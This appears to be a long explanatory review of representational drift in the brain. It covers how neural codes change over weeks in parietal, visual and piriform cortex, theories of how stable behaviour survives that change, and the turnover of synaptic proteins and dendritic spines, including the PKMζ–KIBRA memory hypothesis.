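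About a fifth of the neurons responded to both the stripes and the film, and in these cells too the index was higher for the film in every later session. The difference remained when the researchers cut the film into two-second pieces with grey pauses and ran the stripes without a break, so the film's format did not explain it. Sadeh and Clopath found that arousal could mimic drift in film responses, but to explain the difference, it would have to affect responses to the film more than responses to the stripes. This is possible because the mice saw the stripes first and may have been less alert by the time the film began. The result also varied between animals: in three mice the difference was small or absent, and in three others film responses were less stable from the start but did not move steadily further away.

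Marks and Goard suggest that wiring explains the contrast. Neurons that prefer the same orientation are strongly interconnected, so when one synapse weakens, input from similar neurons can preserve the preference. A film activates mixtures of neurons with fewer such connections. Schoonover and colleagues similarly attribute the drift in piriform cortex to its lack of orderly input. On this view, the same amount of synaptic change could produce a lot of drift in one circuit and very little in another.

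### What could cause drift

One possible cause of drift is continual learning. A network can usually perform a task equally well with many different sets of synaptic strengths, and Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, showed how it could move between these sets. Each input has a part that matters for the task and a part that the network has learned to ignore. The synapses don't change if an input has only the relevant part, because the network already handles it correctly, or only the irrelevant part, because the network gives no output. When both parts are present, the learning rule slightly alters the synapses. Later learning restores performance with slightly different strengths, and these differences accumulate over time.

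In the simplest of Pashakhanloo's models, where every relevant feature varies by the same amount, the formula for the drift rate reduces to

D = η³kλ² / 8(1 − λ)

where η is the learning rate, k is the number of irrelevant features and λ is how much each of them varies, relative to the relevant ones. Doubling k doubles the drift. Doubling λ from 0.2 to 0.4 increases it more than fivefold. The theory therefore predicts that an animal in more varied surroundings should drift faster, even if the variety has nothing to do with the task. Random synaptic noise would not give the same pattern.

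*Representational drift as the consequence of ongoing memory storage* (Devalle, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that, because synapses have limited capacity, storing a new memory alters some of the synapses that hold old ones. The response to an unchanged input therefore gradually becomes less like the original. A model of this process, fitted to imaging data from the mouse hippocampus, reproduced the drift observed there. The model predicts drift wherever a circuit keeps storing memories. The stability of the adult finch's song circuit fits this prediction well, because most of its learning happens early in life. The stability of the rats' striatum is harder to explain, since rats use it for many movements and can still learn new ones. Something would have to protect the established skill from being overwritten.

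Synapses may also change on their own. In a model of the piriform cortex by Morales, Muñoz and Tu (2024), synaptic strengths fluctuate at random over days, while a learning rule based on spike timing counteracts some of the change whenever an odour returns. This would explain why daily exposure slowed drift and why the effect ended when the exposure did. The overwriting theory can also explain both results if each exposure stores the odour again and other smells in the cage overwrite it between exposures. The direction of drift could help to distinguish the two explanations. According to *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, random synaptic changes alone should make responses drift in random directions, while changes caused by experience should move them in a direction that reflects that experience. The paper's evidence favours a role for experience, at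 least in the visual cortex.

In the excitability model from *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, drift requires no change in synapses. Neighbouring neurons inhibit each other, so when one becomes less excitable and fires less, it also inhibits its neighbours less. They take over some of its signalling, and their preferred stimuli shift towards the one it used to signal. The readout stays accurate with the same synapses. Because the unchanged synapses anchor each neuron's tuning, its preferred stimulus can shift only a limited amount, whereas noisy synaptic learning could eventually move it anywhere. Recordings from monkey motor cortex show the predicted limit.

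The model also predicts that a decoder trained on many days will work on new ones, even if a decoder trained on one day fails. In the piriform cortex, training on several days did not help, but Schoonover and colleagues could train on at most four test days to predict the last one, which may be too few to find such a decoder. A bigger difficulty for the model is that familiar and unfamiliar odours drifted at different rates in the same neurons. If a neuron simply became less excitable, its responses to both should change. The effect could differ between odours because each activates different neighbouring neurons, but the model would still have to explain why daily exposure more than halves the drift.

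*Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability* (Delamare, Zaki and colleagues, 2024) combines the two mechanisms. In its model, each time a memory becomes active, the neurons that are most excitable that day join the group that stores it, and learning then strengthens their connections to the others. The readout also has to keep learning. If each recall moves a memory to new neurons, frequent recall should speed up drift, but daily exposure to odours slowed it. The model fits some of the hippocampal results better, because the hippocampal map of a track changed more the longer a mouse ran on it.

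Pashakhanloo's theory has another problem with the piriform cortex. In his models, drift rotates all the relevant responses together, leaving the angles between them unchanged. Zheng and colleagues found this pattern in the bulb, but Schoonover and colleagues did not find it in the piriform cortex. Schoonover's mice had no task, however, so it is unclear which odours, if any, should count as relevant. Varying the smells in the cage while keeping the test odours the same would test the theory more directly, though faster drift in a more varied cage would also fit the overwriting theory.

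No single cause accounts for all these results, and different areas may well drift for different reasons. The time constants for rat motor cortex (29 days, uncorrected) and mouse piriform cortex (28.3 days) are not comparable, even though they are almost identical, because the first describes the timing of spikes during a movement and the second describes the angle between responses to an odour. The rate can also change within a single area, as in the piriform cortex, where it was 0.4° or 1.0° per day depending on what the mouse had recently been smelling. A drift rate from one area therefore can't be applied to the whole brain.

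## Parietal cortex and how stable behaviour is read from changing neurons

The mice in the month-long smell experiment had no task, so the neurons that drifted may not have affected their behaviour. By contrast, mice need the posterior parietal cortex, which receives signals from several senses and connects to areas that control movement, for some tasks in which they use what they see to decide where to go. If its neurons drift while a mouse performs such a task well, different patterns of activity must be leading to the same choices.

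### A month in a virtual maze

In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) trained five mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze. The walls at the start were either white or black, and the next stretch looked the same on every trial. To get a reward, the mouse had to turn left at the junction after white walls and right after black ones. Once the mice had mastered this, the team imaged their parietal neurons almost every day for weeks, while the mice continued to choose correctly on more than 90 percent of trials.

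On any one day, the neurons fired one after another as the mouse ran, and together they covered the whole maze, much as place cells do. But of the neurons with strong location tuning, 60 percent had changed their tuning after two weeks and 80 percent after thirty days. Other neurons became tuned to locations, so the share with a preferred location stayed about the same. About 29 percent of active neurons distinguished the two kinds of trial better than chance on a given day, but only about 2 percent of these did so on every day the team could identify them.

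Changes in behaviour don't seem to explain this. The team modelled each neuron's activity from the mouse's running, position, trial type and rewards. A model fitted on one day predicted the neuron's activity well on neighbouring days but failed after several weeks, even though the mice still behaved in much the same way. The mice were also nearly perfect on the first few trials of each session, so they didn't seem to be relearning the task every day.

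Driscoll and colleagues used light to silence this area on some trials in a separate group of mice, to check that mice need it for the task. Correct choices fell from about 85 percent to just above chance, even weeks after the mice had mastered the task. Silencing the area in the first half of a trial greatly impaired performance, but silencing it in the second half had no significant effect. The light may also have disturbed neighbouring areas.

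This timing counts against the idea that a small group of stable neurons guides the mouse. The twenty most consistent neurons identified the trial type well only near the end of the maze, when the mouse apparently did not need the area. For most of the run, the twenty least consistent neurons identified it better, even with a decoder a few days old.

The team also taught two of the mice a third cue and then a fourth. Neurons that responded to a new cue were especially likely to have responded to the old cues in the previous ten days. Yet the code for the old cues drifted no faster from day to day than before. This is some evidence against theories in which learning drives drift, though two mice are a small sample.

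### Changes that leave the output alone

Suppose a downstream neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by the strength of its synapse. Its output is

y = w·r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N

where r lists the activity of N neurons and w lists the synaptic strengths. If the activity changes by Δr, the output changes by w·Δr, which is zero whenever Δr is at right angles to w. In the earlier example of the tone, where one neuron fired five fewer times on Friday and the other five more, w is (1, 1) and Δr is (−5, 5), so the output changes by −5 + 5 = 0. Neuroscientists call the set of all such harmless changes the null space of the readout.

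With one output, two neurons allow only one harmless direction of change, but 1,000 neurons allow 999. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of any step is the sum of its squared lengths along 1,000 perpendicular axes, one of which can lie along the readout's weight vector w. If the step is equally likely to point in any direction, each axis gets 1/1,000 of the squared length on average, so the typical shift along w is about 3 percent of the step's length (1/√1,000). Even with twenty independent outputs, 98 percent of the squared length would be harmless on average. Most drift can therefore leave the readout almost unchanged even if nothing steers it, as Driscoll and colleagues point out.

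Neurons also rarely reversed their preference between left and right turns. Only 4.7 percent switched from significantly preferring one type of trial to significantly preferring the other, compared with 45–50 percent when the team shuffled the neurons' identities between days. A neuron that merely loses its preference for left turns weakens the signal for a left turn without strengthening the signal for a right turn. Because so few neurons reversed their preference, a decoder trained on one day could still beat chance much later, although its accuracy declined.

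### Why redundancy only delays failure

Small errors from drift add up over time. Suppose drift adds an independent random error with a variance of 1 to the output each day. The variances add, so after 100 days the total variance is 100 and the typical error has grown from 1 to 10. Averaging over more neurons slows this growth but doesn't stop it. If a readout averages N neurons that drift independently, the variance of its error grows at 1/N of the rate for a single neuron, so a readout with ten times as many neurons takes ten times as long to reach a given error.

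Even this calculation is too optimistic for the parietal cortex, because it assumes that drift adds random amounts to signals that otherwise stay in place, whereas many parietal neurons lose their tuning altogether. If half of the neurons that drive a readout stop responding, the readout loses about half of its drive, however many neurons it began with. Neurons that become tuned in the meantime don't make up for this loss unless their synapses happen to have the right strengths.

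Now suppose something removes a tenth of the accumulated error each day before new drift arrives. If V(t) is the variance on day t, then

V(t + 1) = 0.9² × V(t) + 1

The variance levels off at 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, which corresponds to a typical error of 2.3. It gets most of the way there in two weeks. Even a correction of 1 percent a day would eventually hold the variance near 50. So the correction can be weak, but it has to continue for as long as the drift does, and it requires some indication of how far the output has moved from its original value.

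### How much correction the parietal data need

Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, used the recordings from Driscoll's mice to estimate how much a real readout would have to adjust. A decoder that took a weighted sum of the neurons' activity could locate a mouse in the 4.5-metre maze with an average error of 47 centimetres on the day it was trained, compared with about 1.5 metres for guessing. Its error was larger on other days, and grew the further they were from the training day.

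They then looked for a single set of weights that would work on every day, across seven to ten sessions and up to fifteen days. They found one for each of the four mice they analysed, and it was only slightly less accurate than decoders fitted to each day separately. On artificial data with a matching amount of random drift, a shared set of weights failed much faster, so the real drift can't be purely random. It may be concentrated in a few directions. For three of the four mice, artificial drift confined to between 14 and 26 dimensions, about a fifth of the total, gave results similar to the real data. A readout could largely avoid those directions, but some process would have to find the right weights.

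Rule and colleagues measured how far the drift overlapped with the patterns that carry the mouse's position, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect overlap). The average was 0.15, about twice what random drift would be likely to reach. Some of the drift therefore fell outside the null space, and they conclude that it would eventually destroy any fixed readout.

The adjustment needed to prevent this is fairly small. When the team let the weights change between sessions but penalised large changes, 12–25 percent per session was enough to match decoders fitted afresh each day. That calculation used the data from all the days at once, which no neuron could do. So they also tried a simple learning rule that works moment by moment:

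w ← w + η(x − y)r

Here x is the mouse's true position, y is the decoder's estimate and η is a small learning rate. The rule updates each synapse using only its current strength, its input and the error, x − y. The decoder kept up with the drift by changing its weights about 10 percent a day, and it did nearly as well as the best single set of weights for all the days. (The 10 percent is a change in the weights, whereas the tenth in the calculation above was a share of the error.) The same rule needed changes of 93 percent a day to do as well on the randomly drifting artificial data.

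Larger populations need less adjustment per synapse. When the team combined neurons from different mice into an artificial population of 1,238, the required adjustment fell below 4 percent a day, and a real cortical neuron probably has more than 1,238 inputs. Synapses could plausibly change this much. Guiding those changes is harder, because the computer had the mouse's true position at every moment and a neuron doesn't.

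### When a decoder fails but the function doesn't

A decoder fitted to earlier neural activity can fail even though the animal's own readout still works. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that this can happen in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. In a two-layer network, the weights W₁ turn an input x into hidden activity h = W₁x, and the weights W₂ turn h into the output W₂W₁x. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the output stays the same because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel, but the hidden activity changes from h to Qh.

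Suppose a network has one hidden unit with an activity of 4 and an outgoing weight of 3, so its output is 12. If the activity doubles and the weight halves, the output is still 12, but an outside decoder that kept the old weight would now give 24. Braun and colleagues let networks' weights drift at random among values that all produced the same output. A decoder trained on the initial hidden activity quickly became inaccurate, even though the output stayed the same.

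In these networks the second layer compensates because Braun and colleagues allowed only combinations of weights that preserve the output. Their result shows that a function can stay the same while the code for it changes. It doesn't explain what would keep the two layers matched in a brain, where no experimenter excludes the combinations that change the output.

Researchers can also miss a fixed readout that exists. *Stability through plasticity* reports simulations in which a fixed readout worked throughout but was hard to detect from recordings of only part of the population. The multi-day parietal analysis used 101 to 146 neurons per mouse, so the complete circuit may need less adjustment than the recordings suggest.

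### Stable relations between changing patterns

A computer can correct a damaged file by checking it against an unchanging copy. A brain without such a copy might make corrections using the relations between its patterns of activity, if those relations stay the same while the patterns change.

The best evidence that they do comes from Peters and colleagues, who imaged six mice running around a figure-8 maze over 47 days. Each mouse pushed along a robot that held its head, carried the microscope and kept the mouse on a set route. The microscope covered visual, touch and motor areas and the retrosplenial cortex, which helps with navigation. The reward moved from the left loop to the right after the tenth session, but the mice made no choices, so the study tested how the cortex represents a familiar route more than how it supports a decision.

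The team divided the maze into 36 short stretches and calculated how similar the population's activity was at every pair of stretches. These tables of similarities hardly changed between sessions. Their average correlation was 0.957, ranging from 0.973 for neighbouring sessions to 0.939 for the most distant ones. The activity itself changed far more, with an average correlation of 0.33 between sessions. But when the team rotated one session's whole set of patterns to fit another's, allowing mirror images, the correlation rose to 0.979, so the code had largely kept its shape while its orientation changed.

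Any code in which neighbouring places produce similar activity would show some of this stability. The team compared the real tables with ones in which they had shuffled the positions. Shuffling destroys the similarity between neighbours, so the comparison probably makes the result look more surprising than it is. The activity patterns also had the same overall arrangement in all six mice, roughly a saddle that mirrored the maze. This suggests that the maze at least partly maintains the relations, by giving the mouse the same sequence of sights and movements on every lap. It fits the proposal by Eppler and colleagues that stable surroundings serve as a frame of reference for a drifting code.

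All four areas drifted at about the same rate, with time constants between 9.1 and 9.9 sessions. Motor cortex was no steadier than the rest, unlike in the rats that pressed a lever, but here the team measured tuning to places rather than the timing of spikes within a movement. When one area changed more than expected between two sessions, the others tended to as well. The average correlation between these deviations was 0.66, or 0.49 after the team removed the effects of measured behaviour and left out the first three sessions. Areas that keep adjusting to one another would show this pattern. But the team imaged all four areas with the same microscope, and poor matching of cells in one session would make them all look less stable at once. A change in arousal, which the team didn't measure, could have a similar effect.

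Even if drift preserves the relations between activity patterns, a readout with fixed weights can fail. If the activity r becomes Qr, where Q is a rotation, the old weights w give w·Qr, which generally differs from the correct output, w·r. The weights Qw would give the correct output, so an equally good readout still exists, but the synapses have to change to implement it.

Micou and O'Leary tested how well the relations alone could guide that search. Their simulated decoder learned the neurons' tuning on the first day, and after that it used only data on which neurons were active together. Neurons with similar tuning tend to fire together, so one that starts firing with a new group has probably changed its tuning to match. The decoder stayed accurate long after a fixed one had fallen to chance. But correlations show only how neurons are tuned relative to one another. If every neuron's preferred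 direction turned by 30 degrees, all the correlations would stay the same. The decoder therefore has to start from its estimate of the day before, and its errors accumulate. Larger populations delay this, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons.

Sudden changes are easier to follow than gradual ones, which look like noise. In the parietal recordings, Micou and O'Leary attributed about 74 percent of the tuning changes to sudden jumps, compared with 58 percent in the visual cortex, which drifts more slowly. They had predicted this pattern, but they call the result preliminary, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.127). They present their decoder as a best case, not as a description of what neurons do. Testing whether brains do anything similar would require simultaneous recordings of a drifting population and the neurons that receive its signals.

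The ambiguity in the correlations would also matter for reward value. A code could preserve all the distances between outcomes while swapping the good end with the bad end, and the distances alone would not reveal the swap. Something outside the code, such as the taste of sugar, would have to determine which end is good.

Eppler and colleagues cite studies showing that the motor cortex of monkeys and the visual cortex and hippocampus of mice also preserve relations. In an experiment they describe, the relations recovered after researchers destroyed individual neurons, which suggests that something actively restores those relations. The piriform cortex is an exception, since the angles between its responses to different odours changed.

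The networks studied by Braun and colleagues suggest one possible reason for the difference. Many networks that perform a task perfectly have almost arbitrary relations between their hidden patterns. In one, the patterns formed the shape of an elephant. But the task and its inputs determine these relations in the networks that are least disturbed by random noise in their weights. Synapses are noisy, so a circuit with a task to perform might also settle into relations determined by the task, whereas the mice in the smell experiment had no task that could determine them.

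### Neurons that retrain themselves

In *Self-healing codes* (2022), Rule and O'Leary propose that a readout neuron could use its own activity to update its synapses. The idea combines two well-documented kinds of plasticity. Hebbian learning strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Homeostatic plasticity keeps a neuron's firing near its usual level.

A readout neuron might fire at one spot in a maze because a hundred inputs are active there. If ten of them drift and stop being active there, the neuron fires less than usual, which triggers Hebbian learning. The other ninety inputs still make the neuron fire at the right spot, so it strengthens its synapses from any neurons that have recently become active there. As more of the old inputs drift, the new ones drive the neuron instead.

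Rule and O'Leary simulated drift by changing the tuning of 100 input neurons one at a time until the whole population had changed twice. With fixed synapses, a readout neuron fired less and less. Homeostatic plasticity alone kept it active, but its tuning eventually shifted to a random new location. Adding Hebbian learning kept its tuning at the original location.

This broke down over longer periods. After many more changes, the readout neurons came to represent mainly a few prominent locations. Making them compete in the simulation spread them out again, but they could then swap locations with each other. The code lasted longest when the simulation included fixed connections among the readout neurons, which stored which of them normally fire together and used this to correct errors. The most durable version of self-healing therefore includes a stable circuit that is close to a reference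 copy. Rule and O'Leary suggest that areas with steadier tuning, such as the striatum and motor cortex, could contain such circuits.

Self-healing also requires drift to be slow compared with learning and the neurons to be active often enough, through practice or replay during rest. If too much time passes between periods of activity, too few of the old inputs remain for the neurons to learn the new ones.

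The evidence for self-healing in real brains is indirect. Eppler and colleagues reanalysed recordings from the auditory cortex and found that only a model in which Hebbian learning balances random synaptic changes could reproduce the long-term changes. Daily exposure to an odour slowed drift in the piriform cortex, which is also consistent with self-healing. But the theory predicts that a readout neuron keeps its tuning while its inputs change, and neither result shows this.

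### Feedback from the world

Both self-healing and the decoder from Micou and O'Leary rely on the current readout being approximately right. If the readout is already wrong, they tend to preserve the error. Feedback from the world, such as the reward for a correct turn, can correct it. In their 2019 review, Rule and colleagues propose that brain areas could also correct one another. Whenever an area received input from another that differed from what it had predicted, the mismatch would produce an error signal. At the time, they knew of no work that had explored this idea for extensive predictions between areas.

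Correction by reward works only if the animal keeps practising and the outcome carries enough information to change the right synapses. A reward indicates only whether a turn was correct, but the learning rule in the 2020 analysis used the mouse's exact position about five times a second. Seeing the maze walls could supply some of that position information. The analysis shows that error feedback is enough to track real parietal drift, but it does not show that parietal readouts receive such feedback.

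The mice performed well at the start of each session, before any reward that day could correct the overnight drift, which limits how much reward can explain. In the 2020 analysis, the decoder's error seemed to rise slightly at the start of each day before learning reduced it again. With an error that small, the mice could probably still choose correctly between two turns, so correction during the previous session may have been enough. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that associations an animal often practises would stay matched to the drifting code, while those it doesn't practise could be lost. To test this, researchers could keep trained mice out of the maze for a month and then look at their first few choices, before any reward could retrain them.

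Feedback of this kind has a further limit when it comes to values. A mouse can learn from a missing reward that it should have turned left, but not how much it ought to want the reward. If the neurons that signal reward value drifted in a way that changed what the mouse wanted, the mouse might start working for something else, and no error signal from the maze would bring the old preference back.

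## Synapses and proteins that are replaced

A readout can keep up with drift only if its synapses change, but synapses are also traditionally thought to store the brain's memories. Cells constantly break down and replace the proteins that make up synapses. In 1984 Francis Crick asked how a memory could outlast the molecules that store it.

Crick also sketched an answer. As *'Memory and molecular turnover,' 30 years after inception* (2014) describes it, the memory is a chemical mark on a molecule made of several matching parts. When an unmarked part replaces an old one, an enzyme recognises the partly marked molecule and marks the new part too. The mark can therefore outlast every original part, provided that they aren't all replaced at once.

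### How long brain proteins last

A protein's half-life is the time in which half of its molecules disappear. *Precisely measured protein lifetimes in the mouse brain reveal differences across tissues* (Fornasiero, Mandad and colleagues, 2018) reports half-lives measured in living mice. The researchers fed the mice lysine, an amino acid, made with a heavy form of carbon, and checked how much of each brain protein contained it after 5, 14 and 21 days. About half of the lysine in newly made brain proteins came from proteins the body had broken down, which would have made many new molecules look old, so the researchers corrected for this recycling. Most proteins in the cortex had half-lives of between 3 and 13 days.

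Mohar, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *DELTA*, used a different method to measure how long one important synaptic protein lasts. The protein, PSD-95, is a scaffold that anchors receptors on the receiving side of a synapse. The team used an existing strain of mice whose PSD-95 binds fluorescent dyes. They labelled all of it with one colour, then two weeks later used a second colour to label the PSD-95 made since. The mean lifetime across the brain was 14.2 days, which corresponds to a half-life (about 0.69 times the mean lifetime) of just under 10 days.

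If h is the half-life, the fraction of the original molecules left after time t is

N(t)/N(0) = 2^(−t/h)

If a protein has a half-life of 10 days, a year is 36.5 half-lives, and the chance that a given copy lasts the year is 2^(−36.5), or about one in 100 billion. A synapse that started with 1,000 copies would have about one of the originals left after 100 days, and the chance that any remained after a year would be about one in 100 million.

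A few proteins last much longer. Fornasiero and colleagues found that about 5 percent of proteins had half-lives above 26 days, and some had half-lives of several hundred days. The longest-lived included histones, which package DNA, and parts of myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. With a half-life of 300 days, nearly a fifth of the molecules would survive for two years, which is most of a mouse's life. In a person, practically none would be left after fifty years, or about 60 half-lives. Human proteins may last longer than those of mice, but they would have to last far longer to preserve a memory from youth to old age.

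These figures depend on the method. An earlier single-dye technique gave PSD-95 a mean lifetime of 8.1 days in the neocortex (the large outer part of the brain's cortex), while the two-dye method gave 15.2 days in the same strain of mice. Mohar and colleagues ran an independent check with heavy lysine and got 15.9 days, which supports the longer figure. The difference matters little for explaining lasting memories, because a memory that lasts for years has to survive dozens of half-lives on either estimate.

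The rate of replacement also changes with experience and age. In mice that spent two weeks in cages with more to explore, the mean lifetime of PSD-95 fell to 11.8 days. In another experiment by Mohar and colleagues, three mice learned a new rule about which visual cue signaled water, while four continued with the old one. The mice learning the new rule replaced GluA2, a part of many synaptic receptors, faster in several brain regions, most clearly in CA1. *Synaptic proteins that aggregate and degrade slower with aging accumulate in microglia* (Guldner, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reports that neurons of 24-month-old mice broke down their proteins about half as fast as those of 4-month-old mice.

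### Spines that come and go

Many synapses disappear too, so new proteins don't always have a fixed place to go. Attardo, Fitzgerald and Schnitzer (2015), in *Impermanence of dendritic spines in live adult CA1 hippocampus*, repeatedly imaged spines in living mice. Their data best fitted a model in which all the spines in CA1 belong to one population with a mean lifetime of about one to two weeks. If so, only 1 to 12 percent of the spines present on a given day would remain a month later. The mouse hippocampus is thought to hold a memory for only about three or four weeks, so Attardo and colleagues suggest that these memories fade from it as the synapses disappear.

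Some synapses in the neocortex seem to last much longer than those in the hippocampus. A teaching slide from Columbia University summarises a 2002 study by Trachtenberg and colleagues, in which about half of the spines in the adult mouse cortex lasted at least a month and the rest a day or less. A memory that moved from the hippocampus to the neocortex could then rely on the more durable synapses. *Stability and dynamics of dendritic spines in macaque prefrontal cortex* reports that four monkeys also gained and lost spines within a week.

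The figures for the hippocampus are less certain than those for the cortex because hippocampal spines are so crowded. Alzforum's *Synapses Found to Vanish on Same Time Scale as Memories* explains that a two-photon microscope often can't separate neighbouring spines. Two spines can then look like one, and the image may hardly change if either vanishes. Attardo and colleagues addressed this by comparing two-photon images of brain slices with much sharper images from a method called STED.

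Later researchers used STED in living animals. According to the review *Multiphoton imaging of hippocampal neural circuits*, an earlier two-photon study had found that only a small percentage of CA1 spines appeared or disappeared over four days, while STED showed twice as many spines and a turnover of about 40 percent in the same time. *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus* reports that the spines that persisted through all three imaging sessions had larger heads, with a median volume of 0.03 cubic micrometres against 0.02 for the others. Losing 40 percent in four days would imply a mean lifetime of about eight days, close to the estimate from 2015, if every spine were equally at risk, but losses among small, weak spines are little evidence of how long the large ones last.

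Anaesthesia may have distorted the results too. Rais and Wiegert (2026) point out in *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus* that published estimates of CA1 spine survival range from high stability to almost complete turnover within weeks. They add that many of the studies anaesthetised the mice repeatedly, which affects spines. They kept their own five mice awake. Every four days for 16 days, they used light to activate neurons in CA3 on one side of the brain and recorded which of 929 spines in CA1 on the other side responded.

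Of the 175 spines that ever responded, about 82 percent did so in only one of the five sessions. Yet each branch's share of responding spines and average response stayed about the same. The responsive spines were larger than the rest and lasted longer. Some of the changes between sessions may have occurred because these synapses often fail to pass on a signal, although averaging over many trials should have reduced this problem. The stable total is weaker evidence of a stable memory than it may seem, because the light activated many CA3 neurons at once. A branch could have kept its total input while exchanging some CA3 partners for others.

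The imaging studies make it fairly certain that small CA1 spines turn over rapidly, but they don't settle whether a minority of large spines lasts for months.

### Changes without activity

Synapses change in strength and size, and form and disappear, even when neurons are silent. Eppler and colleagues attribute these changes to chance events inside the synapse, such as receptors moving in and out and proteins being replaced at slightly different rates. They cite theoretical work suggesting that these random changes are at least as large as those caused by learning.

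Inactivity alone therefore can't protect a memory. Van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Learning continually with representational drift*, argue that if nothing opposed this turnover, learned connections would slowly return to their original state and the animal would forget. Practice can oppose the turnover, as can the kinds of correction that might keep a readout accurate as activity in the parietal cortex changes. But people also remember things they haven't thought about for years, which suggests that some of the maintenance happens inside the synapse, without rehearsal.

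### PKMζ and KIBRA

An early candidate for this internal maintenance was CaMKII, an enzyme whose copies can activate one another. In 1985 the neuroscientist John Lisman proposed that a group of such enzymes could stay active while its members were replaced one by one. Later experiments indicated that CaMKII is crucial for starting to strengthen a synapse but not for keeping it strong.

Researchers have since shifted their attention to PKMζ, an enzyme that strengthens synapses by increasing the number of receptors in them. Most related enzymes have a built-in brake that a signal must release, but PKMζ has none, so it stays active for as long as it exists, which in the hippocampus is only days. *KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory* (Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a scaffold protein called KIBRA holds PKMζ at the synapses that learning has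 strengthened, and that new copies of both proteins join as old ones break down.

They first tested this in slices of mouse hippocampus. A strong burst of stimulation to one set of fibres strengthened its synapses for hours, an effect called long-term potentiation. Three hours later the team added ζ-stat, a drug that stops PKMζ from binding to KIBRA. The strengthened synapses weakened, while those of a second, unstimulated set of fibres did not change. After the team washed the drug out, the lost strength did not return in the next four hours, although the slice could still form new potentiation. If something else had stored the change and PKMζ had only produced the extra strength, that strength should have come back.

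The team then trained mice on a slowly rotating platform, where the mice had to keep walking to avoid a shock zone. A day later, the team gave some of them ζ-stat in the hippocampus. Two days after that, with the shocks off, the untreated mice still avoided the zone, but the treated ones did not. The treated mice could learn to avoid a zone in a new setting as well as the others, so the drug had removed a memory without damaging the ability to form one. ζ-stat also removed a learned fear of a tone when given in the amygdala, an area important for fear. A second blocker, K-ZAP, which mimics the part of KIBRA that PKMζ binds to, erased the memory of the shock zone even when the team injected it four weeks after training.

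A single pair of the two proteins could not last that long. Hsieh, Cano and colleagues (2026), in *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory*, explain that a pair eventually separates, and loose PKMζ breaks down quickly. A cluster of three or more pairs could survive, because when one molecule is lost, the rest can still hold a place for a new one. Suppose, for illustration, that each place in a cluster is empty a tenth of the time, independently of the others. Three places would all be empty a thousandth of the time, and six places a millionth. Larger clusters would therefore be much less likely to empty completely, though the risk would never be zero.

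Such a cluster is close to what Crick imagined, but it has no separate reference copy. If the whole cluster falls apart, no record of it remains at the synapse. This would explain why the potentiation did not return after the drug was gone.

Nobody has yet seen these clusters in a synapse. Hsieh and colleagues predicted their shape with AlphaFold 3, a program that computes how proteins fold and fit together. According to the prediction, ζ-stat blocks the site where one pair joins the next, so it should erase old memories. It erased a four-week-old memory in an experiment with five treated and five untreated mice. This result fits the cluster theory, but a drug that only broke up the pairs would have had the same effect.

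### Mice that remember without PKMζ

The main objection to PKMζ's proposed role in memory dates from 2013, when two groups reported that mice without the gene for it had normal long-term potentiation in the hippocampus and normal memory. ZIP, the drug used to obtain much of the original evidence, reversed potentiation in these mice too, so it must have been acting on something other than PKMζ.

The reply is that a related enzyme, PKCι/λ, takes over. Normally it acts only briefly, in the first stage of strengthening a synapse. In *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial* (2026), Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues deleted the PKMζ gene in adult mice and trained them on the rotating platform. A week later the mice had about four times the usual amount of PKCι/λ in the relevant part of CA1, and they remembered the shock zone.

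The team then removed both enzymes from the hippocampus. In the first half-hour session, the eight mice without either enzyme learned to avoid the zone as well as eight mice that lacked only PKMζ did. But the mice without either enzyme did not improve from one day to the next, and in the final test they entered the zone about as soon as they had before any training. In brain slices from these mice, long-term potentiation faded within an hour or two.

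This answers the 2013 objection well, but the mice lost both enzymes before training, so the experiment can't show whether they failed to keep a long-term memory or never formed one. The evidence about keeping memories comes from the blockers, which the team injected after training. Those experiments also avoid the problem with ZIP, because neither blocker affected memory in mice without PKMζ. A drug that harmed memory in some unrelated way should have harmed it in those mice too.

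Even so, PKMζ can't be the whole explanation. In normal mice, ζ-stat in the hippocampus did not affect their memory of a place where they had received a shock, so the brain can keep some memories by other means. *From Synapses to Circuits, the Role of KIBRA and the WWC Family* reports that mice have poorer spatial memory both when they lack KIBRA and when they produce about two and a half times the normal amount, so more KIBRA doesn't always improve memory. Much of the evidence also comes from one group of collaborators. Another laboratory is working on the same idea in the sea slug *Aplysia*. Its paper *Generating models for isoform-specific PKM-KIBRA interactions with BIFC, stabilization and AlphaFold 3* (Amoah, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) proposes that persistently active enzymes maintain strength at specialised synapses.

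The enzyme results are also hard to reconcile with the imaging. The memory of the shock zone still depended on the hippocampus after four weeks, and Attardo and colleagues estimate that about nine in ten CA1 spines are gone by then. A cluster of proteins can persist while its individual proteins are replaced, but it is lost when its spine disappears. Either the clusters are in the minority of spines that last, which would fit the finding that strong synapses are more durable, or something copies the strength from an old spine to a new one. Researchers could find out which by labelling the clusters and watching the same spines for a month.

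### Other ways to outlast the parts

Prion-like proteins are another candidate. A prion is a protein whose abnormal shape spreads to other copies of the same protein. Some brain proteins that control the production of other proteins may behave similarly. Once learning had changed the shape of a few copies at a synapse, they would convert each new copy that arrived. The shape would persist, as the mark does in Crick's scheme, and the synapse would keep making the proteins it needs to stay strong.

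But a process that spreads by itself is hard to stop or to confine to one synapse among thousands. *A Biochemical Blueprint for Long-Term Memory* lists high fidelity and the ability to forget as requirements for any such mechanism. The experiments with ζ-stat also count against prions, because a self-spreading shape that had been storing the strength of those synapses should have restored it once the drug was gone. Such a shape might still store memories that the drug doesn't affect.

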